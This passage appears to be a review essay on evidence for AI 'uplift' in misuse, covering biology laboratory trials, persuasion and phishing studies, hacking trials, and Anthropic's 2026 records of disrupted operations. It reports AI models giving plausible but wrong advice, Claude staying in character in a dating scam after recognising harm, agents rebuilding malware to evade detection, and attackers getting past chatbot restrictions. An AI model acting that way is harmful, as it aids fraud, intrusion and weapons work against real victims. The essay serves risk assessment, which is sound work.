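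The trial's five tasks used safe materials to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed the core workflow, and completing all three was the main measure of success.

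Four people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

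Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though the estimated probability that it helped at all was 85.5%. For the core workflow, the estimate was 1.32, which would raise the control group's 6.6% success rate to about 9%. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

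The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core workflow without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters also expected a large effect. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The result is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't make novices several times better at this work, but weak evidence against a moderate improvement.

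A real attacker's job would be harder in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask strangers for help, none of which the trial allowed.

Participants may not have used the AI well. One of the trial's authors points out in an essay published by METR that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. However, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less helpful than they had first believed, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because it is easier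 to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

The trial cost $1.9 million, and four people spent over a year on it. AI companies launched four new leading models during the eight weeks alone. The METR essay therefore recommends a large trial about every six months, to check whether the cheaper tests that companies run on each new model are reliable.

### How much bad advice contributed

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a re-examination of the trial. They read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. That task began with a choice of materials and method, which participants could make entirely on a computer, so AI should have been especially useful at this step.

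According to the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so it looked as if the other 44 had failed for lack of practical skill. But the original count had included anyone whose request contained the right materials, even if it contained several wrong ones too. The notebooks recorded what people actually used in their last attempt:

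| Result for the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used a combination of materials that couldn't work | 27 |
| Used a workable combination but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used a workable combination and method, but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Thirty-one people failed with an unworkable plan, and 17 failed with a workable one. The success rate was 41% among the 29 people with a workable plan, compared with 21% among the 56 people in the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and concluded that this partly explains the trial's low uplift. The DNA task was the only one of the five on which the AI group succeeded less often than the control group.

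The 41% success rate among people who chose well probably overstates how well everyone could have done, because those people may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If the 31 people with unworkable plans had got good advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12. The effect on the main result is harder to estimate, because the main result also required success at two other tasks.

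Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", Hindustan Times reported. Novices were poorly equipped to notice these errors.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is reasonable, but better advice on one step doesn't guarantee that more people will finish the whole workflow.

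### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some people saw the trial as confirmation that laboratory biology depends on tacit knowledge, while others thought the models weren't good enough yet. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better models may make little difference to novices for some time, but if the main obstacle is bad advice, each new model makes it easier for novices to succeed.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that the main barrier for an untrained person is more often skill than knowledge. In their small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure. Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference,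 chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which raised the success rates.

The pilot showed one way AI can be bad at physical work. In an early version, participants could talk to ChatGPT and show it video, but it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The researchers switched to a text-based reasoning model, which seemed to solve the problem, although users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

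Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, writing for SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure and spot common failures takes weeks to months, by their estimate, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but think the simplest forms of misuse don't require it. They also argue that basic laboratory skills can't be very rare, because US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

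The Active Site results partly support both sides. The designers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the control group managed it without AI or a teacher. This fits Jia and colleagues' estimate of how quickly people learn the basics. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan for the DNA task still failed, and very few people in either group completed the core workflow.

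Jia and colleagues are probably right that "tacit knowledge" is too broad a term. Their claim that the easier skills are enough for misuse is harder to assess, partly because nobody can safely test it. They have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and experienced people can forget how hard a skill was to learn. The designers of the Active Site trial consulted experts and ran pilots, but still expected almost three times as many people to succeed without AI as did.

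According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a chatbot's help, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no clear relationship between chatbot use and success. The Institute gives no success rates for people without AI, so its laboratory results don't show how much of the success was due to the chatbot.

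### Biology on a computer

AI helps novices much more on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, either with or without AI.

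Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

But the AI often did better alone than with a novice. In Vaccaro and colleagues' terms, the uplift ratio was high while the synergy ratio was often below 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting the best out of the models. As models overtake even experts, users also find it harder to tell which answers to overrule. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

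The UK AI Security Institute found a similarly large effect on planning. It asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for recovering a virus, and the odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

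These effects are large, but the tasks resemble the tests on which AI already does well. Answering questions about an experiment doesn't require the manual skill needed to carry it out, or involve practical problems such as contamination.

### Trials with trained biologists

Few developers publish trials with human participants. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed one for Anthropic and none for six other leading developers. It apparently left out OpenAI's 2024 study. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that the company's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

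Anthropic has since tested people with more training. For its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, it gave doctoral-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
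|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete procedure, and even the best attempt contained two critical failures. Anthropic adds that even a perfect procedure would be difficult for experts to carry out.

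The groups were small, and the results are noisy. Biologists did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, perhaps because they had three days to fit in the 16 hours and the earlier group had four. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI did about as well alone as with a person, and here the people were trained biologists.

In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the AI and likely to work. They noticed that the model would elaborate on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. The trial had no group working without AI, so it indicates how good the plans were but not how much the AI improved them.

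Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a trial with a defensive task. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The biologists on two teams had expertise in plant diseases, and those on the other three had only general training in microbiology. The teams with plant disease expertise scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best general team outscored one of them on every measure. Of the nine participants who were asked, seven thought they couldn't have done the task without the model.

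All five teams had AI, so the exercise doesn't measure uplift directly. It suggests that AI can make up for much of a generalist's lack of specialist knowledge. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model missed. In the same report, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. The errors included wrong orders of magnitude and figures that turned out to be guesses.

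*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique on LessWrong, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably can't replace a world-leading weapons specialist. It objects that the conclusion depends on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, and that no outside organisation checked it. Both criticisms are fair, particularly because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

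### Whether novices or experts matter more

No public trial seems to have compared trained biologists with and without AI in a physical laboratory. The METR essay explains some of the difficulties. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, success at original research is harder to define, and work on dangerous problems needs closer supervision. Experts also vary more in ability, so one small group could easily be more skilled than another by chance. Researchers could reduce that problem by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten non-scientists.

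A good argument for testing experts first is that they can probably make use of a better model before novices can, because they ask more precise questions and recognise more of the wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, makes a similar point about people with basic university training in biology. If governments wait for novices to succeed in a trial, AI may already have been helping more capable people for some time. Attackers have also tended to be trained. For example, the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

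The argument for testing novices is that their numbers can outweigh a low chance of success. Suppose AI raises that chance from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 for 30 million novices, and from 5% to 10% for 100,000 trained people. If they all tried, there would be 9,000 more successes among the novices and 5,000 more among the trained people. If AI only doubled the novices' chance, to 2 in 10,000, the novices would have 3,000 more successes, fewer than the trained people's 5,000.

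A trial the size of Active Site's couldn't distinguish between these cases. With a success rate of 4 in 10,000, a group of 77 novices would produce 0.03 successes on average. A trial may therefore find no difference between two groups of novices even when AI has quadrupled the number of people in the population who could succeed. This is a good reason to measure partial progress and to include trained people, whose success rates are high enough for a trial to detect a change.

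People with some training may deserve the most attention. They far outnumber experts and are much more able than novices to notice a bad answer. Active Site found no clear evidence that participants with more experience benefited more from AI, but it had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant practice.

### Persuasion, phishing and hacking

Other kinds of misuse, such as persuasion, involve no laboratory work. Persuasion is unusual because the AI can interact directly with the target, so researchers usually measure how much the AI influences the target rather than how much it helps a user.

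In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about political issues. A conversation changed people's opinions about 40% to 50% more than a short written message from the same kind of AI. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added much less. With persuasion training, a small open-weight model could match a much larger commercial one, which limits the protection from safeguards that exist only on commercial systems. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

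Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran similar experiments before elections. In the United States, an AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about four points on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, AIs moved opposition voters by around ten points. But the participants had agreed to talk to the AI, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade voters to do so.

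Neither result shows how much AI adds to what a human campaigner could do. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with human debaters in short online debates. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the cases where AI and humans weren't equally persuasive. The human debaters were ordinary members of the public, so a professional might have done better. Personal information also helped more than Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, perhaps because the debates were set up differently.

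Comparisons are easier for phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to click a link. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 volunteers. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, compared with 54% for personalised emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for emails by AI with some human help. With about 25 people in each group, the true rates could easily differ from these by 20 percentage points.

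AI more than quadrupled the success rate for an amateur who would otherwise have sent the generic email. It barely changed an expert's success rate but removed most of the work. An expert who can write 20 good emails a day might use AI to send 20,000, so a trial that measured only the quality of each email would miss most of the uplift.

Controlled trials have produced little public evidence about how much AI helps people hack. In *CyberSecEval 3*, Wan and colleagues at Meta (2024) gave 62 employees practice hacking challenges, first without AI and then with Meta's Llama 3. About half were experts in attacking computer systems. The novices completed 22% more stages with AI and the experts 6% fewer, but neither change was statistically significant. Everyone used the AI second, so practice may explain some of the novices' improvement.

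That trial is now a poor guide to the risk. Llama 3 was a chatbot that gave advice, while the best agents of late 2026 can take over a simulated company network when given only a goal. A novice who lets such an agent work without interfering should do about as well as the agent does on its own. New trials with 2026 agents would be most useful for the parts of an attack that existing tests leave out, such as choosing a target, avoiding the target's security staff and profiting afterwards.

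### Uplift with and without physical work

We should expect more uplift when no physical step remains, because a novice working on a computer can always hand in the AI's answer. Anyone willing to defer to the AI can therefore do at least as well as the AI alone. In a laboratory, a chatbot can't carry out the work itself, so the value of its advice depends on how well the person can follow it. Consistent with this explanation, uplift was about 4.2 on Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks and 1.4 on a typical Active Site task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital work.

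The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, though, because one measures accuracy on test problems, the other measures completion of practical tasks, and the participants were different. In the Active Site trial, AI helped most clearly with growing cells, which is physical work, and failed at a choice that people could have made on a computer. Growing cells is a routine procedure with plenty of published instructions, while the DNA task required an exact answer to a specific problem. In mid-2025, whether the AI's advice was correct seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the work was physical.

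As models correct those mistakes, physical skill should account for more of the remaining difficulty. Repeating the Active Site trial with 2026 models would test this. If many more people had a workable plan but few of them finished, tacit knowledge would be a stronger protection than SecureBio's researchers believe. If the completion rate also rose sharply, the weak 2025 result would have been due mostly to weak models.

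## Recorded misuse of deployed systems

People have used AI to spy on governments, extort money from companies, build surveillance systems and run scams. Much of the public evidence comes from AI companies, which investigate suspicious accounts and sometimes publish what they find. Unlike tests, these records involve real attackers and victims, but they show little about what the same people would have done without AI.

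The most detailed collection of cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, which means secretly using one company's model to train another's. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, and says they aren't typical.

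For the hacking cases, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it. Its investigators consider speed, scale and depth, which roughly mean how fast an operation moved, how many targets it reached and how far it got into each. They judge uplift after the fact rather than measuring it in controlled trials.

### From adviser to operator

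The earlier landmark is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and attributed to a suspected state-sponsored group. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the campaign stood out because the attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to free security-testing tools and let it run commands, examine the results and decide what to do next, from the first survey of a target to the theft of its data. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

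Most attackers who misused AI earlier had used it for advice or to write code. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the November group's method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some had built their own software to direct the agents, and others had downloaded it.

One of the state-linked groups was Russian-speaking. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports that connect the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI helped to research the targets, run the phishing campaigns, carry out parts of the break-ins and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People chose whom to attack, directed the intrusions and refined the automated workflows. The group stole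 email from at least eight organisations, the development software for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

These attackers were evidently skilled already, and AI mainly made them faster. Defenders normally gain some time when they learn to recognise a piece of malware, because the attacker has to write another. This group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Microsoft had published a report in July on the method the group used to reach hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, which gives the case some outside support.

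### Extortion in hours

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic disrupted several suspected affiliates. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then used AI agents for nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. An access token lets its holder into an account without a password.

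The criminals gave the AI agents general goals, such as finding valuable data, and often didn't understand the systems the agents were searching. They handled the extortion and sold the stolen records themselves. A technology provider lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and the criminals posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. In another break-in, an attacker started with one stolen credential and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

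The three-hour figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how long the same people used to take. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts before these cases. Its affiliates' ability to exploit systems they didn't understand is more informative, because it suggests they became more capable as well as faster.

### A surveillance system for Mali

A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a national surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number.

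Anthropic calls Claude the project's "primary engineering workforce". The consultant decided what to build and asked for a legal authorisation check to be removed from the part of the platform that writes dossiers. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the finished platform because it runs on local computers with a local AI model.

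The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. Anthropic doesn't trace any abduction to the platform, so the platform's contribution to physical harm is unknown. The case is still good evidence that AI able to replace a team of human engineers can strengthen an existing government's control, even if it is no better than they are.

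AI can also replace language skills. In another operation, a Chinese speaker who knew no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. Claude translated replies as they arrived and checked whether the messages sounded convincing. Anthropic suspects, with low confidence, that this person was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude refused several of the most serious requests, including help with covert interrogation.

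### A guided rocket and a bird flu study

A cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance software for a rocket, and was also working on longer-range missiles. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a job, such as writing code, doing research or reviewing another copy's work. The members supplied the hardware and the expertise to work with it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude what had gone wrong.

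Anthropic has no evidence that the cell deployed a working weapon, so there is no known harm yet. As in Mali, the ban came too late to undo everything, because the cell had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

The biology cases are harder to call misuse. In one, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude on a study of how a highly dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher worked at a credible institution in a region Anthropic doesn't serve, and hid where they were connecting from. Claude helped plan the study, analyse data and write up the work. The researcher's group would have to do the laboratory work, and it probably had access to the virus. Anthropic found no attack or release, and doesn't claim the researcher intended any harm. Such a study could help scientists spot a dangerous strain early if one arises naturally, but it could also show someone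 how to make one.

Anthropic's filters confined this researcher to two of its weakest models, and the company judged the models' help to be mainly clerical. A scientist in a different case got much more help from Claude Opus 5. In about an hour, it drafted a whole grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, with the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The filters allowed this because the proposed experiment was meant to weaken the virus.

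Both researchers were trained scientists who thought the help was worth evading restrictions to get, so neither case shows an amateur gaining the ability to make a weapon. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Scams, propaganda and copied models

Fraud is the clearest example of AI increasing the scale of misuse. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. At one message a minute for eight hours a day, sending that many messages would have taken about 350 people working every day.

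The operation still hired some real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to handle live video calls and other checks that Claude couldn't pass. This is a simple example of users relying on people for tasks that an AI system with uneven abilities can't do. Customers paid to keep chatting, and some told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. According to Anthropic, Claude stayed in character even when it had identified the harm in its reasoning.

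Propagandists had trouble finding an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most drew little visible response. The operations that reached the most real people worked through state broadcasters, including Russian ones, that already had listeners. Automating the writing helped much less than one would expect from the volume of output, because writing was never the hardest step.

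Distillation fits least well with the other six areas because it involves copying a competitor's product rather than using AI to hurt someone. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of using the answers to train its own models. Distillation matters for misuse mainly because the copy may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

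### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Individual cases can't show what most attackers use AI for. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, examined 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

| What the attackers used AI for | Share of accounts |
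|---|---|
| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to another inside a network | 6.5% |

Most attackers therefore used AI to prepare, and few used it to move through a network they had entered. This was changing by the second half of the year, when attackers used AI less often for tool development and phishing and more often to search for accounts inside a network.

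The researchers also gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of attackers with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. It could explain all of it if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at catching the riskier accounts, relative to the others. No public figure rules that out, but the change in what attackers asked for suggests that at least some of the rise is real.

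Investigators used to treat a wide range of techniques as a sign of skill, because each one took time to learn. Attackers can now ask AI for a technique when they need it. The median account used 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues think might have indicated a well-resourced group five years earlier. The group behind the November 2025 campaign got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The November group differed in having software that let an agent link techniques together and choose among them without waiting for a person.

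Across all the accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, accounting for about 7% of the variation. An attacker's assessed technical skill had a similar correlation, 0.28, with the rest of the score. The weak link between skill and risk may partly come from how the researchers built the score, because it rises when the model contributes more, and unskilled people presumably need more help.

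### Boko Haram's chatbots

Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, and published the results in July 2026. The former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosive devices, according to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*. They said that foreign Islamic State trainers had begun bringing paid subscriptions and laptops in about 2023, and had taught selected commanders how to get past the chatbots' restrictions.

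Both factions of the movement set up dedicated AI units. NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI* reports that the units included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers, and that one had 23 members. Bomb-makers would tell the chatbot what materials they had and return to it when they had a problem. Commanders also asked how to use captured weapons that were unfamiliar to everyone in the group. The units therefore helped specialists work through problems and gave other fighters some knowledge they lacked.

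One former member said the group had learned from AI to send 20 fighters on some raids where it would once have sent 200, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. In the same article, Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, describes AI as a "force multiplier" that is less likely to produce new kinds of attack. That fits the interviews, in which nearly everything the fighters describe is a better way of doing what they already did.

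Juelich's findings don't depend on an AI company's choice of cases, but they rest on interviews with defectors speaking from memory. Premium Times notes that the study has no platform records or forensic evidence. Juelich says the study can't determine whether AI measurably improved the group's abilities, only that former members believed it did. The interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, so their accounts concern chatbots far weaker than those of late 2026.

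DW reports that researchers believe an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali has used AI to help modify drones, and that supporters of Islamic State and of right-wing extremist groups share AI prompts and split the cost of subscriptions.

### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic argues that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals, so investigators can no longer use an attack's sophistication to tell who is behind it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* makes the stronger claim that states have lost the skill advantage they once had over lone criminals.

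In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, used AI agents to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The agents surveyed the targets, reviewed code and checked one another's findings. The attacks targeted 42 organisations and breached at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from one of them, including people's political opinions, then built a search engine that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name.

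With Claude's help, one activist built a custom scanning tool and developed a previously undocumented way to break in. Anthropic describes the case as AI turning low-level activists into advanced attackers, but does not establish what this activist could do beforehand.

In another case, a Chinese-speaking group in Hunan targeted roughly 50 organisations and had AI search for software flaws around the clock, which produced more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. Two of its members were undergraduates with relevant training. Both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking at another.

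| Case | What the people seem to have brought | What AI mainly added |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage | Professional skill | Speed |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Criminal experience | Speed, and an understanding of unfamiliar systems |
| Hunan group | Training in computing and security | Continuous labour |
| French-speaking activist | Unclear | The work of a team |
| Mali surveillance | A consultant's direction | Software engineers |
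| Recruitment in Syria | Intelligence priorities and contacts | Arabic |
| Yemen rocket | Weapons hardware and expertise | Guidance software |
| Bird flu study | Scientific training and a laboratory | Mostly clerical help |
| Boko Haram | Fighters, engineers and bomb-makers | Advice, of unmeasured value |

Most of these people already had relevant skills, and AI helped them work faster, do more or gain a related skill. The ShinyHunters affiliates, the recruiter in Syria and the Boko Haram fighters with unfamiliar weapons come closest to novices gaining an ability, but even they had experience of crime, intelligence work or war. None of the cases clearly shows a complete beginner carrying out a sophisticated attack.

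Independent researchers are more sceptical that AI helps beginners. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier to cybercrime. It mostly helped people who could already program, who used it in place of the websites and notes they used to copy code from. Beginners found ready-made attack scripts more useful than AI, and they valued the company of other hackers as well as the knowledge. AI most clearly disrupted work that criminals had already largely automated, such as social media bots, search result manipulation and some romance scams.

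*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, also only partly supports the idea that AI makes crime accessible to everyone. It found that 86% of AI-related content was in the early stages, where people discuss skills and methods. The later stages, in which criminals commit the fraud and extract the money, had only eight mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events. Guru and colleagues, using data from inside an AI company, likewise found that most attackers used AI for preparation.

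Forum posts are an imperfect guide to behaviour because criminals have good reasons not to discuss a theft in progress, and someone with a capable agent has less need to ask strangers for help. Hughes and colleagues also studied the ordinary criminal underground, excluding states and serious organised crime, and published in March 2026, before most of that year's improvement in hacking agents. Their results and Anthropic's can both be right, since a few ambitious attackers may have gained a lot while the typical forum member gained little.

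Anthropic's claim is therefore well supported if it means that one person can now do work that used to take a team, but much less so if it means that the person doesn't need to know anything. Beginners may soon be able to do such work, given how little direction the best agents needed in AISI's tests, but the recorded cases don't yet show beginners using agents that way on real networks.

### Who chooses the evidence

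A company that publishes its most notable cases can show that a type of misuse has happened, but not how often. Even the 832 accounts are a selection, because Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to classify. Nobody outside the company knows how many attackers it missed, and the most careful ones are probably the hardest to catch.

Anthropic also has commercial reasons to care how people read its findings. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. By publishing vivid accounts of blocked attacks, the company advertises its safeguards, and in the distillation cases it accuses its competitors. But it also admits to several embarrassing failures, including Claude's complicity in the dating scam, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole account as marketing.

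Companies also seldom report harms they don't look for. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that AI companies concentrate on catastrophic weapons, hacking and rogue AI, and give too little attention to terrorists. Terrorism isn't among Anthropic's seven areas, even though Juelich's interviewees named Claude among the tools they used.

Each AI company sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. The dating studio used other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and to make pictures. One platform for virologists automatically sent a competitor's more permissive model the questions that Claude would refuse. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing information. For example, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a network of fake political posts in Kenya. But no company can see how an open-weight model is used on a private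 computer, so the published record probably understates misuse of those models.

Investigators must also infer what people wanted. Someone who asks for ransomware leaves little doubt about their intent, but a virologist who hides their location may be planning a weapon, avoiding a commercial restriction or trying to get a grant. Anthropic bans people for many kinds of rule violations, including using Claude from a country where it isn't offered, and a violation like that isn't evidence that the person meant to hurt anyone.

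Finally, the records don't show how much these groups would have achieved without AI. The Russian group would have spied on Ukraine anyway, and Boko Haram was killing people long before ChatGPT was released. Investigators could do more to estimate AI's effect, for example by comparing a group's speed and number of victims before and after it adopted AI. This would be weaker evidence than a controlled trial, because groups change in other ways too, but better than a judgement about a single campaign.

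### Stronger models and mass-casualty attacks

Nearly all of Anthropic's cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved its stronger Fable or Mythos-class models. Safeguards and restricted access partly explain this. For instance, when the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, the protections hindered it, and its staff moved to models they thought were less well guarded.

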